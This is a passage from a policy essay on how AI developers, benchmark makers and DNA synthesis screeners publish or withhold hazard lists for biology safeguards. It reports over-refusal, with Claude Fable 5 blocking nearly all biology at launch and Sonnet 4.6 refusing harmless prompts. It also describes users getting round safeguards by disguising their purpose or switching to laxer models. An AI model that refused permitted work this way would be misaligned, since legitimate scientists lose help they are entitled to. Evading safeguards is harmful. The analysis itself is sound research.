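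| Cybersecurity, on Opus and Sonnet in July 2026 | A block | Two categories with examples | Apply for an exemption, or use a form to report or appeal |

A security tester could use the cyber help page to work out which category her request had probably triggered and whether applying was worth her time. A biologist has only headings like "virology", with no explanation of where teaching ends and research begins. There is no obvious security reason to withhold a biology page as detailed as the cyber one. Listing ransomware as a category does not teach anyone to write it, and in 2025 OpenAI published biology definitions more specific than "toxicology". Short labels may work less well in biology, though, because OpenAI's two dual-use categories differ mainly in level of detail.

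Anthropic offers blocked users one general reassurance in its *Usage Policy*, which states that a block does not by itself mean that the user broke the rules. This matters most in the safety margin, where the company thinks the user is very likely innocent.

### Verification programmes

Scientists blocked by the classifier can seek access through the Life Sciences Verification Program, which Anthropic developed with the US government. The program had enrolled its first participants by September 2026. Anthropic said that its Mythos models were then available only to a set of US organisations, and that it was working with the government to admit more organisations in the US and abroad. With Mythos 5.2, life scientists can apply for access.

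Participants get the Mythos version of the model, with biology safeguards meant for professional research and development. All the other safeguards stay on. By default, Anthropic keeps their conversations for 30 days to monitor for misuse, which may deter drug companies that keep their unpublished compounds secret. A planned system would store the data on the customer's own infrastructure instead.

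In June an Anthropic spokesman told the Journal that the company planned to offer such models to life scientists "without these safeguards". In its September announcement, the company instead promised different safeguards. Verified scientists will therefore still face limits, though looser ones than the public does, and neither the announcement nor the Mythos 5.2 page mentions showing them the rules behind those limits. Because they may ask more than the public, they will be able to learn more about where the limits are, but they will learn it by trial and error, as everyone else did in June.

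Anthropic has explained admission more fully for its Cyber Verification Program. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), the October version of the help page, describes three levels of access and lists the grounds on which it may refuse an organisation. It considers:

- whether the organisation's main business is defence against attacks,
- whether Anthropic can confirm who the organisation is,
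- whether a government could force it to hand over access,
- whether it mainly serves military, intelligence or police customers.

Requirements are stricter at higher levels, and at the highest level Anthropic and the US government jointly review every organisation. Applicants can use this list to judge their chances, and critics can object to any item on it.

Vetting users changes what the risk model has to do. A public classifier must guess from the wording whether a question about toxins comes from a pharmacologist. Once someone has checked the pharmacologist's employer, the rules can permit far more, and most of the judgement is about the person rather than the text. Vetting can also produce mistakes that better classifier rules wouldn't fix. For example, a careful scientist at a small laboratory abroad may fail it even though all her questions would be harmless.

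### Publishing safeguards and withholding suspects

In 2025 Anthropic said it was publishing its report on the AI Safety Level 3 protections to advance public discussion of how to develop AI safely, which it said requires exchange between developers, policymakers, civil society and the public. Anthropic asked for feedback then and again in its August 2026 announcement. Users can readily supply examples of bad blocks, which are useful for tuning, but they can't say whether a rule is wrong if they haven't seen it. Anthropic therefore gets feedback on the rules themselves only from the experts it chooses.

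Anthropic made different choices about what to withhold when it wrote about suspected misuse. Its September 2026 report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, covers activity that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including five biological cases. McPhillips reports in *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*, for CNN, that the users were working scientists who had got round the company's regional restrictions and disguised the purpose of their research. Anthropic acknowledged that it could not be certain whether they intended harm.

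Anthropic did not name the scientists, their institutions or their countries, partly because of that uncertainty, according to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*. The article says the company also withheld the specific biological agents, but it mentions the chikungunya virus, and CNN mentions bird flu, so Anthropic seems to have withheld only finer detail. Withholding the names protects people who may be innocent, and that reason would apply even if nothing in the cases were technically sensitive.

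An outside expert would also need the missing names. Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, told Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, that nobody can determine from the published cases whether the research was linked to a weapons programme. He would want to see the researchers' publications and funding, their institutions' affiliations, and other evidence about the country. The pathogens alone prove little, because all of them cause disease somewhere and scientists have good reasons to study them. Disguise is more suspicious, but another expert observed that the cases are also consistent with legitimate researchers wanting the same help their American colleagues get.

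Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity that it associated with hostile states' institutions and found about 35 biological research efforts. It described most as ordinary civilian science and some as having notable potential for other uses. It gave no numbers for either group, but "most" implies that at most about 17 could have been anything other than ordinary science. Even a search aimed at the most likely suspects found mainly ordinary research, which fits the earlier arithmetic about rare events. Publishing the exact split would identify nobody and would give readers a rough idea of how often closer examination supports Anthropic's suspicions.

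These cases are weak evidence about the Fable 5 classifier. The chikungunya case dates from May, before Fable 5 was released, so an older model handled it. A group wanted help with a grant application and, when Claude refused, took the request to a different AI model with weaker safeguards. Anthropic did not name that model, and doing so would have pointed other people towards it. But Anthropic also did not say whether the other model answered, which would have shown whether Claude's refusal made any difference.

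## Hazard taxonomies published by outside researchers

BioTIER is a benchmark (a standard test for comparing models) that measures how often a model answers dangerous questions about biology. A lone biologist cannot responsibly write such questions, so SecureBio, the nonprofit that also tested GPT-6 Astra, assembled a team to create the benchmark. Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026) published the taxonomy behind the test in *BioTIER* but kept nearly all of the questions under managed access, releasing them only to approved applicants, as some holders of hazardous DNA sequence data also do.

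### Three sets of prompts

| Set | Prompts | Content | Recommended for the public | Recommended for verified researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe Avoidance | 249 | A narrow range of the most dangerous topics | Refuse | Refuse |
| Biomedical dual-use research of concern | 149 | Research knowledge with notable potential for misuse | Refuse | Answer |
| Related Biology | 144 | Harmless biology, including questions that touch on dangerous subjects | Answer | Answer |

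The scheme resembles OpenAI's three categories, but SecureBio intends it for the whole industry. Marshall and colleagues also want developers to remove the first set's content from training data. They would exempt only researchers who check whether the removal worked.

The third set is more demanding than it sounds because 10 of its 24 themes lie close to the boundary, on subjects such as epidemiology and the diplomatic history of biological weapons. In a similar set about banknote forgery, a shopkeeper's question about what to do with a suspicious note would lie close to the boundary, because it mentions forgery but answering it wouldn't help a forger.

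SecureBio developed the taxonomy with RAND, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience and other partners. Fifteen experts with PhDs then wrote all the prompts by hand. Each prompt went through three rounds of review and needed the reviewers' consensus. The team had language models score the approved prompts for qualities such as detail and required skill, looked for gaps, and wrote more prompts to fill them. The wording ranges from blunt requests to questions embedded in a research scenario, and some prompts name no organism, so a model can't do well just by reacting to alarming words.

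Marshall and colleagues print all 53 themes, each with a short description and the number of prompts it contains. They also print nine prompts in full, three from each set. They withhold the other 533 prompts, the finer categories below the themes, and the name of the theme on which the models did worst. Organisations with a track record in AI safety research can ask for access.

A dangerous test question can reveal as much as an entry in a classification guide. A forger who reads a question about which of two named coatings gets past a particular scanner learns that the scanner and the coatings matter. Keeping such questions secret avoids this and also makes it harder for a developer to train a model on the test. Because developers can obtain its prompts, SecureBio has withheld some to detect such training.

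Publication already lets outsiders dispute the themes and how SecureBio would have models respond to the printed prompts. The second set includes methods of measuring how much virus a sample contains. Virology students learn these methods, and a teacher might well move the simpler ones to the third set. In one of the printed prompts, a scientist wants help redesigning or defending a project that a safety committee has flagged. SecureBio would have models refuse her unless someone has verified her identity.

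### Scores for 52 models

Between April and July 2026, Marshall and colleagues ran every prompt ten times on each of 52 models from ten developers. They counted a response as a refusal if the developer's system blocked the request, or if a jury of three small language models found that the answer lacked the specific content requested. Polite but general answers count as refusals under this definition, as would the high-level replies that OpenAI allows the public to receive on high-risk biology.

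Models refused between 5.6% and 96.4% of the 398 prompts in the first two sets. Results varied much less on the 144 harmless prompts. Most models answered over 98% of them, and the lowest score was 76.3%, which SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* gives as 75%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused the most prompts in both parts of the test.

Both scores are necessary because a model that refused all biology prompts would score 100% on the dangerous ones and 0% on the harmless ones. At launch, Fable 5, which is not among the 52, came close to refusing all biology.

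Marshall and colleagues argue that the strictest models err near the boundary rather than restricting general biology broadly. Their counts support this only in part, because Sonnet 4.6 also refused some ordinary biology questions. It refused 33 harmless prompts in at least seven of ten attempts. These were 23 of the 60 prompts close to the boundary (38%) and 10 of the 84 on ordinary subjects such as protein engineering (12%).

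At the other extreme, one model answered 379 of the 398 dangerous prompts, so a person whom a strict model refuses can often ask a lax one instead. SecureBio runs a public tracker that shows both scores for each model. The tracker puts pressure on lax developers, but it also shows misusers which models to try. Anthropic avoided this when it declined to name the model that the chikungunya group had turned to. The tracker probably gives misusers little extra help, because they could find a lax model themselves after a few attempts.

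Marshall and colleagues conclude that developers should agree on a shared definition of dangerous biological content. They concede that uniform rules could give every model the same blind spots.

### A hidden boundary that moved

On 2 July, SecureBio retested four models it had first tested in May, using the same prompts and grading.

| Model | Dangerous prompts refused in May | Refused on 2 July | Change in percentage points | Relative change |
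|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.9% | 95.0% | +0.1 | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45.5% | 73.5% | +28.0 | +62% |
| GPT-5.5 | 67.2% | 52.3% | −14.9 | −22% |
| Grok 4.20 | 80.2% | 68.0% | −12.2 | −15% |

SecureBio describes the change in Gemini's refusals as an increase of almost 30% and mentions a period of three months. The paper shows a rise of 28 percentage points, or more than 60% in relative terms, in less than eight weeks, between 11 May and 2 July.

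These shifts are too large to be chance. Each score averages 3,980 responses, so two runs of an unchanged model should normally agree to within about two points. The jury is also unlikely to have caused Gemini's rise, because it plays no part in counting refusals that come from a filter outside the model. Such refusals made up none of Gemini's total in May and nearly all of it in July, so Google had evidently added a filter or switched one on.

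Using its own questions and no developer's hazard list, SecureBio found where each model's boundary lay, roughly how strict it was, and that three of the four boundaries had moved within two months. Scores on harmless prompts changed by no more than about two points, so the test also showed how much the stricter filter affected ordinary users. A similar test could supply the detection rates that Anthropic omitted when it announced its 85% cut in biology fallbacks.

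The results also give some information about the form of the hidden rules. Marshall and colleagues compared which prompts each model refused and found that the models differed most in how often they refused. The second largest difference correlated modestly (0.36) with how practical the prompts were; Anthropic's models refused conceptual questions more often than other developers' models did. This correlation fits the emphasis on level of detail in OpenAI's published definitions.

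The test can't show why a boundary moved. OpenAI may have deliberately narrowed its rules for GPT-5.5, raised a threshold or broken something by accident, and finding out which would require its own records.

The test uses single messages in English and doesn't try to bypass safeguards, so a model with a high score may still comply when a user persists or tries to get around them. Wrong answers count the same as correct ones, so a low refusal rate shows what a model is willing to discuss, but not how much its answers would help anyone. Each harmless theme has only six prompts, so one refusal changes the theme's score by 17 points.

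### Whose view of danger the test measures

The labels are a more serious limitation. BioTIER measures agreement with SecureBio's experts, and a developer can score badly simply by disagreeing with them. Suppose a company shares their view of the first set but thinks that anybody should get answers to dual-use questions. A model that followed this policy perfectly would refuse 249 of the 398 dangerous prompts and score

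249 / 398 ≈ 63%.

Several OpenAI models scored between 67% and 76%. The combined score doesn't show whether one of these models refused nearly everything in the first set and little in the second, or answered many of the most dangerous questions.

The same problem affects Gemini's improvement on BioTIER, which Marshall and colleagues take as evidence that a developer can make a model safer without making it much less useful. But the changes were spread broadly across the themes of both sets. When the new filter refused to give a virologist a dual-use answer she had good reason to want, BioTIER counted the refusal as an improvement. The loss of usefulness is small only for people who accept that the public should not have those answers. Verified access would remove much of the disagreement, but the models in this test could not identify the user.

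One theme in the first set has 12 prompts, and 36 of the 52 models answered all of them. Even the four strictest models answered between six and ten. Marshall and colleagues call the theme a blind spot, and they may be right that nearly every developer has overlooked a serious danger. But SecureBio's experts may instead consider the subject more dangerous than most other specialists do. Outside biologists can't tell which explanation is right, because the theme's name is withheld from the paper for safety reasons.

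Withholding the subject's name was still sensible, because naming a subject that most models freely answer questions about would point misusers to it. SecureBio can tell developers the name privately, and it could publish the name later, once developers have closed the gap or explained why they see none.

Several AI companies helped fund BioTIER's development. Marshall and colleagues state that funders had no role in the taxonomy, the prompts or the analysis. A second, independently chosen group of experts could relabel a sample of the prompts to test how much the labels depend on who assigned them.

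### Taxonomies with more of the text in public

Some developers of small safety classifiers publish taxonomies that cover every kind of harm. These taxonomies differ greatly in how much detail they give on weapons.

*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) introduces a free classifier that Astroware AI, a small company, modelled on Anthropic's constitutional classifiers. Its constitution has 46 files divided into 2,940 subcategories. Three of the files cover chemical weapons, biological weapons, and radiological and nuclear weapons. The paper prints an excerpt from the file on violence, which shows how an entry works. The entry on arson lists words that both arsonists and innocent people use, such as "accelerant", and the innocent uses that a classifier is most likely to mistake for arson, such as a fire investigator's report. For each harmful subcategory, a language model writes pairs of prompts that share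 vocabulary and differ only in intent.

A nuclear weapons entry in this format would be an indicator list much like NNSA's, along with the benign subjects the classifier should allow. The paper doesn't include one. For weapons, it gives only a few one-line headings and some harmless related topics, such as reactor safety and the history of arms-control treaties. However, the conclusion says that the work is open so that others can inspect the constitution. If the release includes the three weapons files, it gives far more detail on the subject than anything OpenAI or Anthropic has published. The section "Limitations and Responsible Release" warns that the classifier checks only users' prompts and can't secure an AI agent, but it doesn't discuss whether publishing lists of weapons-related cues could help anyone.

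The paper also shows how much a classifier's error rate depends on whose rules define an error. The HaloGuard team reviewed 1,420 cases in which its classifiers disagreed with the labels of public benchmarks, using its own constitution as the standard. It decided that the benchmark was wrong in 77% of the apparent misses but only 3% of the apparent false alarms. For example, one benchmark had labelled a request for paraphrases of "I hate you" as harmful, and most readers would probably agree with the team that it isn't. These corrections lowered the smaller model's miss rate from 9.5% to 3.1% without any change to the classifier. The team had an obvious interest in the result because it was judging its own classifiers, but readers who can see the rules and the disputed prompts can check its decisions.

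In *Opir*, Stepanov and Smechov (2026) go further in publishing labels. Their taxonomy has 16 broad categories and 854 labels at the most detailed level, including 67 under weapons of mass destruction and 177 under biological, medical and environmental harm. According to the paper, an appendix reproduces all 854. In the section on responsible use, Stepanov and Smechov discuss biased judgements and weak translations, and warn against relying on the classifier alone for decisions about jobs or policing. Like the HaloGuard team, they do not discuss the risk of publishing the weapons labels.

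MLCommons, a consortium that develops AI benchmarks, published a hazard taxonomy as part of AILuminate. Cruz Filho, Neves and colleagues (2026), in *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification*, describe AILuminate's first version as a list of 12 hazards, one of which covers weapons, with some public sample prompts. A category that broad is safe to publish but gives critics almost nothing to check. When Cruz Filho and colleagues built their own classifier on AILuminate, they merged weapons with violent crime, partly because they found too little public training data on weapons for a separate category.

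| Taxonomy | Overall size | Part on weapons or dangerous biology | What readers can see of that part |
|---|---|---|---|
| BioTIER | 53 themes | 29 themes | A description of each theme, and 6 of 398 prompts |
| HaloGuard | 2,940 subcategories in 46 files | 3 files | One-line headings in the paper, and a statement that others can inspect the constitution |
| Opir | 854 detailed labels | 67 labels on weapons of mass destruction | All the labels, according to the paper |
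| AILuminate | 12 hazards | 1 hazard | The category, and sample prompts |

The HaloGuard and Opir papers do not discuss risk, but this omission is less alarming than it looks. Their labels name topics in a few words without describing methods, and the lists are long and unofficial, so they reveal far less than a short government list would. HaloGuard's lists of cues are closer to the kind of detail that NNSA guards, and its developers should have explained why they considered them safe to release, or which ones they withheld.

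Outside experts can check these published lists, which they cannot do with NNSA's. A nuclear engineer could read Opir's 67 weapons labels in an afternoon and look for gaps and for labels that would flag her own work. But her corrections would help only the users of products that run Opir. For Claude and ChatGPT, an open list can at most help outsiders decide what to ask about the private lists.

The large developers have a shared public document on biology, the Frontier Model Forum's taxonomy of biological safeguards. It classifies defences and leaves each company to define the hazards. It gives companies a common vocabulary for their safeguards, and it carries little risk because it contains no list of dangerous topics. Without such a list, however, a company could adopt every defence in the taxonomy and still block the wrong questions.

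## Hazard lists in DNA synthesis screening

Unlike AI developers, companies that make DNA to order can screen against hazard lists that governments publish. A biologist orders a gene by sending the company its sequence, written in the letters A, C, G and T. Before making the DNA, most companies compare the sequence with a database of sequences of concern, which are stretches of DNA that come from dangerous pathogens or code for toxins. If they find a match, they look into the customer, the institution and the intended use before deciding whether to fill the order, as Gammack explains from inside the industry in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*.

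Baum, Berlips and colleagues (2024), in *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis*, compare DNA synthesis screening to printers that refuse to print counterfeit money. They add that a list of biological threats, unlike a printer's rules, could help an attacker.

### Public names and private databases

The official lists name organisms and toxins openly. The US select agent list covers pathogens and toxins that laboratories may hold only under federal rules. The Australia Group, an informal group of governments that coordinate export controls, publishes similar lists for exporters. According to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, the 2024 US screening framework classed a sequence as being of concern if its best match belonged to an agent on the select agent list or, for international orders, on the US export control list. It exempted sequences that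 also occurred in an unregulated organism.

To turn a list of names into a database, someone has to collect the genomes, decide which stretches matter and set how close a match must be. The 2024 framework left the choice of software to the companies, which could buy it, use an open-source tool or write their own. According to IFP's *Preventing the Misuse of DNA Synthesis*, members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry body founded in 2009, make up about 80% of the industry and all screen against the consortium's Regulated Pathogen Database.

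| List or database | Who keeps it | What outsiders can see |
|---|---|---|
| Select agent list | US government | Every organism and toxin by name |
| Australia Group lists | Participating governments | Every organism and toxin by name |
| Regulated Pathogen Database | Industry consortium | That members must screen against it |
| In-house screening software | Each company | Whatever the company discloses |
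| SecureDNA | No single party, by design | The criteria for inclusion, and matches with public hazards |

Publishing the names of listed organisms makes compliance possible. A company anywhere can read the lists before it sells its first gene, and a laboratory can find out before it orders whether to expect questions. A refused customer can check whether the organism is listed and whether her sequence falls under the exemption, and can use what she finds to contest the refusal. A scientist whom Claude Fable 5 passes to a weaker model has no comparable list or exemption to check.

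Scientists can criticise a public list too. When the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) drafted the first federal guidance, it took comments for 60 days and received 22 responses, which it answered in its *Screening Framework Guidance for Providers of Synthetic Double-Stranded DNA* (2010). Anyone who could read the lists could check the conclusion in HHS's revised guidance (2023) that lists of regulated pathogens were no longer enough, because other sequences can also contribute to harm when someone puts them into a new genetic setting.

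There is much less evidence that public lists cause harm. The MIT Media Lab, where several of SecureDNA's developers work, argues that adding a newly discovered threat to a public database so that companies can block it also gives attackers a blueprint and a reason to use it. This is an argument about incentives, and nobody appears to have documented an attack that began with the select agent list or the Australia Group's list. Such a link would be hard to find, since attackers have no reason to reveal where they got the idea. The argument is weak for established pathogens, whose dangers every microbiology student learns, and much stronger for threats that only a few specialists have noticed. Secrecy may come too late even for those threats, as Baum and colleagues mention a research programme that already keeps a public list of viruses ranked by threat level.

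People in the field also disagree about how much to disclose about the screening itself. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) lists "strategic ambiguity" among the goals of Sentinel Bio, a funder of biosecurity work. Under this approach, policies and disclosures should leave a bad actor unsure which companies might let an order through. Greg Sadler, who heads the Australian group Good Ancestors, wants more publicity, arguing in EIN Presswire's *Experts call on Agriculture Minister to close AI-enabled biosecurity gap* (2026) that screening deters only people who know about it. A government could satisfy both by announcing that screening is compulsory without disclosing which companies do it badly. SecureBio's public tracker of AI models, by contrast, shows which models refuse least.

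### How SecureDNA screens against a hidden list

SecureDNA is a free screening system that keeps both the customer's order and the hazard list secret. It uses a hash, a function that turns a text into a number that nobody can directly turn back into the text. Hashing alone would not protect the list, because anyone could hash every published virus genome and check for matches in the database. Baum and colleagues therefore add a secret key, which neither the DNA company nor the database holds. Separate computers called key servers apply the key without seeing the data.

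The usual mathematics for this uses powers:

1. The company's software cuts the order into all its overlapping windows of a fixed length, such as 30 letters. An order of 1,000 letters has 971 such windows. It hashes each window x to a number H(x).
2. It picks a random number r and sends the key servers H(x)^r. This step is called blinding.
3. The key servers raise what they receive to their secret key k and return H(x)^(rk).
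4. The company removes r, which only it knows, and has H(x)^k.
5. It sends H(x)^k to the database, which holds H(y)^k for every hazardous window y. If x and y are the same, so are the two results.

In a small example, every result is replaced by its remainder after division by 23, the window hashes to 3, r is 2 and k is 5. The company sends 3² = 9. The key servers compute 9⁵, which leaves 8. The company undoes the blinding by raising 8 to the power 6, which leaves 13. The power 6 reverses the power 2 because powers repeat every 11 steps here and 2 × 6 is one more than 11. If a scientist had added the same window to the database, it would be stored as 3⁵, which also leaves 13, so the two match.

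The key servers received only the 9, which doesn't reveal the starting number, because any other starting number in this system (apart from 1) would also have given 9 with a suitable r. Real systems use numbers so large that nobody can work out k by comparing inputs with outputs.

The key servers also limit how fast anyone can submit windows, to roughly the rate at which the world could plausibly order DNA, so that no one can recover the list by running every known genome through the system. A single key server would still attract thieves, so the designers split the key into shares. In Baum and colleagues' example, five servers hold one share each and any three can answer a query, so the service keeps running if two fail. A thief would need to break into three servers before the shares next change, perhaps within two weeks.

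| Party | What it learns | What it does not learn |
|---|---|---|
| DNA company | Whether its own order matches | The rest of the list |
| Key servers | How many windows somebody submits | The order, and the list, unless enough of them collude |
| Database | Which hashed entries an order matches | The order's letters, and what the entries stand for |
| Scientist who adds a hazard | Her own entry | Optionally, anyone else's entries |

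The database returns a verdict of "accepted", "alert" or "denied", along with a signed, time-stamped receipt showing how many windows it checked and against which version of the list. A company can keep the receipt to prove that it screened an order. For hazards that are already public, the company can also see which part of the order matched. A customer whose order matches a hidden entry presumably gets only the verdict, so she can't dispute the reason for it.

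Baum and colleagues tested the system on more than 67 million letters of DNA in real orders from companies in the United States, Europe and China. It would have denied 0.41% of the genes, and they found no random false alarms, since every denied gene was closely related to the hazard it matched. That is an impressive result for the matching, but they defined a false alarm by reference to the list. Of the genes that matched an entry and were not common laboratory sequences, the system would have denied 47%. Viruses related to a listed hazard accounted for 18 of those percentage points, or almost two-fifths of the denials. Nearly all of these relatives can cause disease in people or animals, so the denials may well be right, but a virologist who works on a milder relative might call some of them false alarms.

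As with any classifier, such a test can't reveal a hazard that is missing from the list, and the system would issue a valid receipt for it. A harmless sequence on the list is also hard to find, because the scientist who added it may be the only person who knows it is there. The software removes sequences that also occur in harmless organisms, which limits the effect of such mistakes.

Outsiders can examine the criteria for the hazard list and the screening system that uses it, but they cannot examine the entries in the same way. The public criteria cover all pathogens and toxins under Australia Group, US, Chinese and EU export controls, and every virus known to spread between people. Cryptographers who studied the system, partly from its source code, did not break the encryption but found a weakness in how its parts confirm each other's identity.

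### Managed access at IBBIS

Hidden lists are one way to handle dangerous detail. Researchers at Microsoft and elsewhere tried another with a study published in Science in October 2025. They had found that AI protein-design tools could produce sequences that screening software missed. They worked on fixes with DNA companies and biosecurity organisations for ten months, and published only after the fixes were in wide use. They still had to decide how to handle the data and code.

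The team consulted government agencies, international biosecurity organisations and policy experts. Some wanted everything published to make the work reproducible, while others wanted restraint. The outcome, described in Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology*, was managed access through a nonprofit, the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS). The material is tiered by hazard, from low-risk summaries through sensitive technical data to the most critical software.

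Applicants give their identity, their affiliation and their reason for wanting the material. A committee of biosecurity experts decides whether to grant access, and successful applicants sign an agreement that includes a promise not to disclose what they receive. SecureBio's gated release of the BioTIER prompts works similarly.

Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to run the programme permanently, which should leave it freer to make decisions that Microsoft dislikes than a yearly grant would. If IBBIS closes, another trusted organisation will take over. IBBIS can lower the restrictions when the risk falls.

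This is better than secrecy for anyone who wants to check the study, because a competent critic can get the data without persuading the people she is criticising. But much depends on the committee, and Microsoft's description gives no criteria beyond legitimacy and relevance and doesn't mention an appeal or any plan to publish the number of refusals. The confidentiality terms could also make criticism less useful, because a researcher who finds a mistake in the restricted data may be able to announce it but not show it. The agreement could address this by letting her publish any conclusion the committee agrees is safe.

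### Rules in the United States and Europe

For most of its history, screening was voluntary in the United States. HHS issued its guidance as best practice in 2010, the industry updated its own standards in 2017, and the government revised its guidance in 2023, according to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026). The White House science office's *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024) then set out what companies should do. Anyone with federal life-science funding had to buy from companies that followed the framework, though companies largely vouched for their own compliance.

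Under an executive order of 5 May 2025, agencies had to revise or replace the framework, according to ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. The replacement took 18 months, during which companies did not know which rules to prepare for. The old framework had set 13 October 2026 as the date for a wider standard requiring companies to catch sequences with dangerous functions, even if they resemble nothing on a government list. *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* (Ram, 2026) reports that the promised guidance had still not appeared eleven days before that date.

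The White House issued the replacement policy on 5 November 2026. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* summarises it. Recipients of federal life-science funding will have to buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the benchtop machines that make them, from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must check every order of 50 or more nucleotides with a screening system that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified. A laboratory that violates the policy can lose its funding and become ineligible for up to five years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

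The most important change for transparency is that NIST will maintain the list of sequences of concern and the algorithm for identifying them. Until now, each company has interpreted the public lists for itself. If NIST publishes the official version, companies would share a single standard that critics could examine and help correct. It is unclear from NTI's summary whether NIST will publish it. NIST could mark the detailed entries as controlled unclassified information, but it would still need a legal ground to refuse a request for them.

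NIST will also test suppliers and their screening systems with simulated attacks. It has already run a less adversarial test, in which it sent tool makers sets of sequences without telling them which were dangerous. Such tests can check a hidden list because the tester needs to see only the screening results. But a test that NIST builds from its own list would miss whatever the list misses. The US nuclear agency's test of Anthropic's classifier has the same weakness. Independent specialists could help by writing some of the test sequences without seeing NIST's list.

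NIST's duties depend on funding, and Drew Endy of Stanford doubts that the money will arrive in time, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), which relays a report from *Science*. Kevin Esvelt of MIT, one of SecureDNA's developers, welcomed the policy but found some of its key terms vague. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins noted that the policy leaves out machines already in use.

The policy doesn't cover private buyers either. A bill that Senator Tom Cotton introduced in January 2026 would direct the Secretary of Commerce to require screening of orders and customers, according to Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*. NTI wants Congress to merge it with a House bill and cover every supplier selling in the US. Universal coverage would also ease a conflict with strategic ambiguity, which arises because laboratories need to know which suppliers are certified,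 but a public register also lets everyone else identify the uncertified ones.

Europe has moved more slowly. A May 2026 EIN Presswire release still described the EU, the United Kingdom and New Zealand as taking steps towards requirements. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) predicts that American rules will spread anyway, because foreign companies that want American customers will have to meet them. If so, NIST's list, including its omissions, could become the working standard in countries that had no say in it. SecureDNA offers a partial alternative by tagging each hazard by region, so that one database can be used under different national rules.

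### What carries over to language classifiers

AI developers could issue receipts like SecureDNA's without revealing their rules. A filter could sign a record for every conversation it checked, giving the time and the version of the rules. If Anthropic's filters had done this, an auditor comparing the number of records with the number of conversations would soon have noticed that the filters were off for the company's contractors. Users could also have used the version numbers to tell whether Fable 5 began answering "What is protein?" because Anthropic had changed the classifier.

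Blind tests, tiered access for researchers and exemptions for vetted users can also be used for dangerous-content classifiers. SecureBio already runs something like the blind tests. SecureDNA lets an authorised laboratory attach a digital certificate to its order, and Anthropic and OpenAI similarly give verified scientists a less restricted model.

SecureDNA's hidden matching would not work for a language classifier. It detects only identical texts, because changing one letter produces a completely different hash. SecureDNA handles variation by computing in advance which variants of a hazard to include. This is feasible because DNA has four letters and the windows are short, so only 126 sequences differ from a given 42-letter window by a single substitution. Nobody could list in advance all the ways to ask where to buy paper that feels like a banknote. A language classifier has to classify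 questions by meaning, so it needs the unhashed question, and its rules have to describe what makes a question dangerous.

A sequence also specifies the same molecule whoever orders it. The company can therefore check for a match before asking about the customer, and Baum and colleagues estimate that fewer than 100 orders a day worldwide would need the customer check. The question about banknote paper can't be split this way, because its danger depends on who is asking, and the earlier messages in the conversation may be the only evidence of that. Two careful reviewers applying the same rules can disagree about it, whereas comparing the same sequence with the same database always gives the same result.

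Matching a sequence against the database is well defined, but deciding which sequences belong there takes judgement, and it takes more as regulators move from named organisms to dangerous functions. US research policy made a similar move in July 2026, from a mainly list-based model to a risk-based one, according to Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research*. Risk-based rules can cover threats that no list has named yet, but scientists can no longer check a list to see whether the rules apply to them. They need written guidance with examples of borderline cases, as does a biologist whose question a chatbot has refused.

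## Disclosure laws and their redaction rules

Until recently, Anthropic and OpenAI could decide for themselves how much of their risk models to publish. Four legal texts now limit that choice. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois' SB 315 requires safety frameworks and yearly audits from January 2028. In the European Union, developers can show that they comply with the AI Act by signing and following a code of practice. None of the four texts requires anyone to publish the rules or the hazard list behind a classifier, but they determine when a developer has to explain a redaction in a public document and who else may read the removed material.

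| | What the public gets on weapons safeguards | What the developer may remove | Who sees the full version | Consequence of an unjustified removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | A safety framework, and summaries of risk assessments for each new model | Whatever it must remove to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to obey another law | Nobody outside the company by right | Up to $1 million per violation |
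| RAISE Act (New York) | The same, with the framework "in detail" | The same | Nobody by right, though a state office may consider requiring copies of frameworks | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for each later violation |
| SB 315 (Illinois) | The same, plus a redacted audit report | The same | A private auditor | As in New York |
| EU code | At most summaries | Details that would weaken safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information | The EU's AI Office | Enforcement by the European Commission under the AI Act |

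### What developers have to publish

California's SB 53 covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, according to the enacted text archived in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have heavier duties. They must publish a framework describing how they approach ten subjects, including their safeguards against catastrophic risks and their use of outside parties to test those safeguards. With each new model, they must also publish a transparency report that summarises the risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. A system card can serve as this report.

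Both documents can be very general. A developer worried about forged banknotes could probably comply by writing that it runs a classifier on conversations about currency and tests it before each release, without disclosing the classifier's topics, rules or error rate. The law also gives large developers a reason to stay vague, because it penalises them for breaking their own frameworks, and a promise to apply suitable safeguards is much harder to break than a promise to check all traffic.

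The law requires every frontier developer to publish "any generally applicable restrictions or conditions on uses" of its model, but doesn't define the phrase. It might cover classifiers, although the drafters probably had usage policies in mind. A classifier that blocks nearly all of biology, as Claude Fable 5's did at launch, restricts what everybody can use the model for. If the phrase does cover classifiers, developers must disclose at least the broad subjects that they block.

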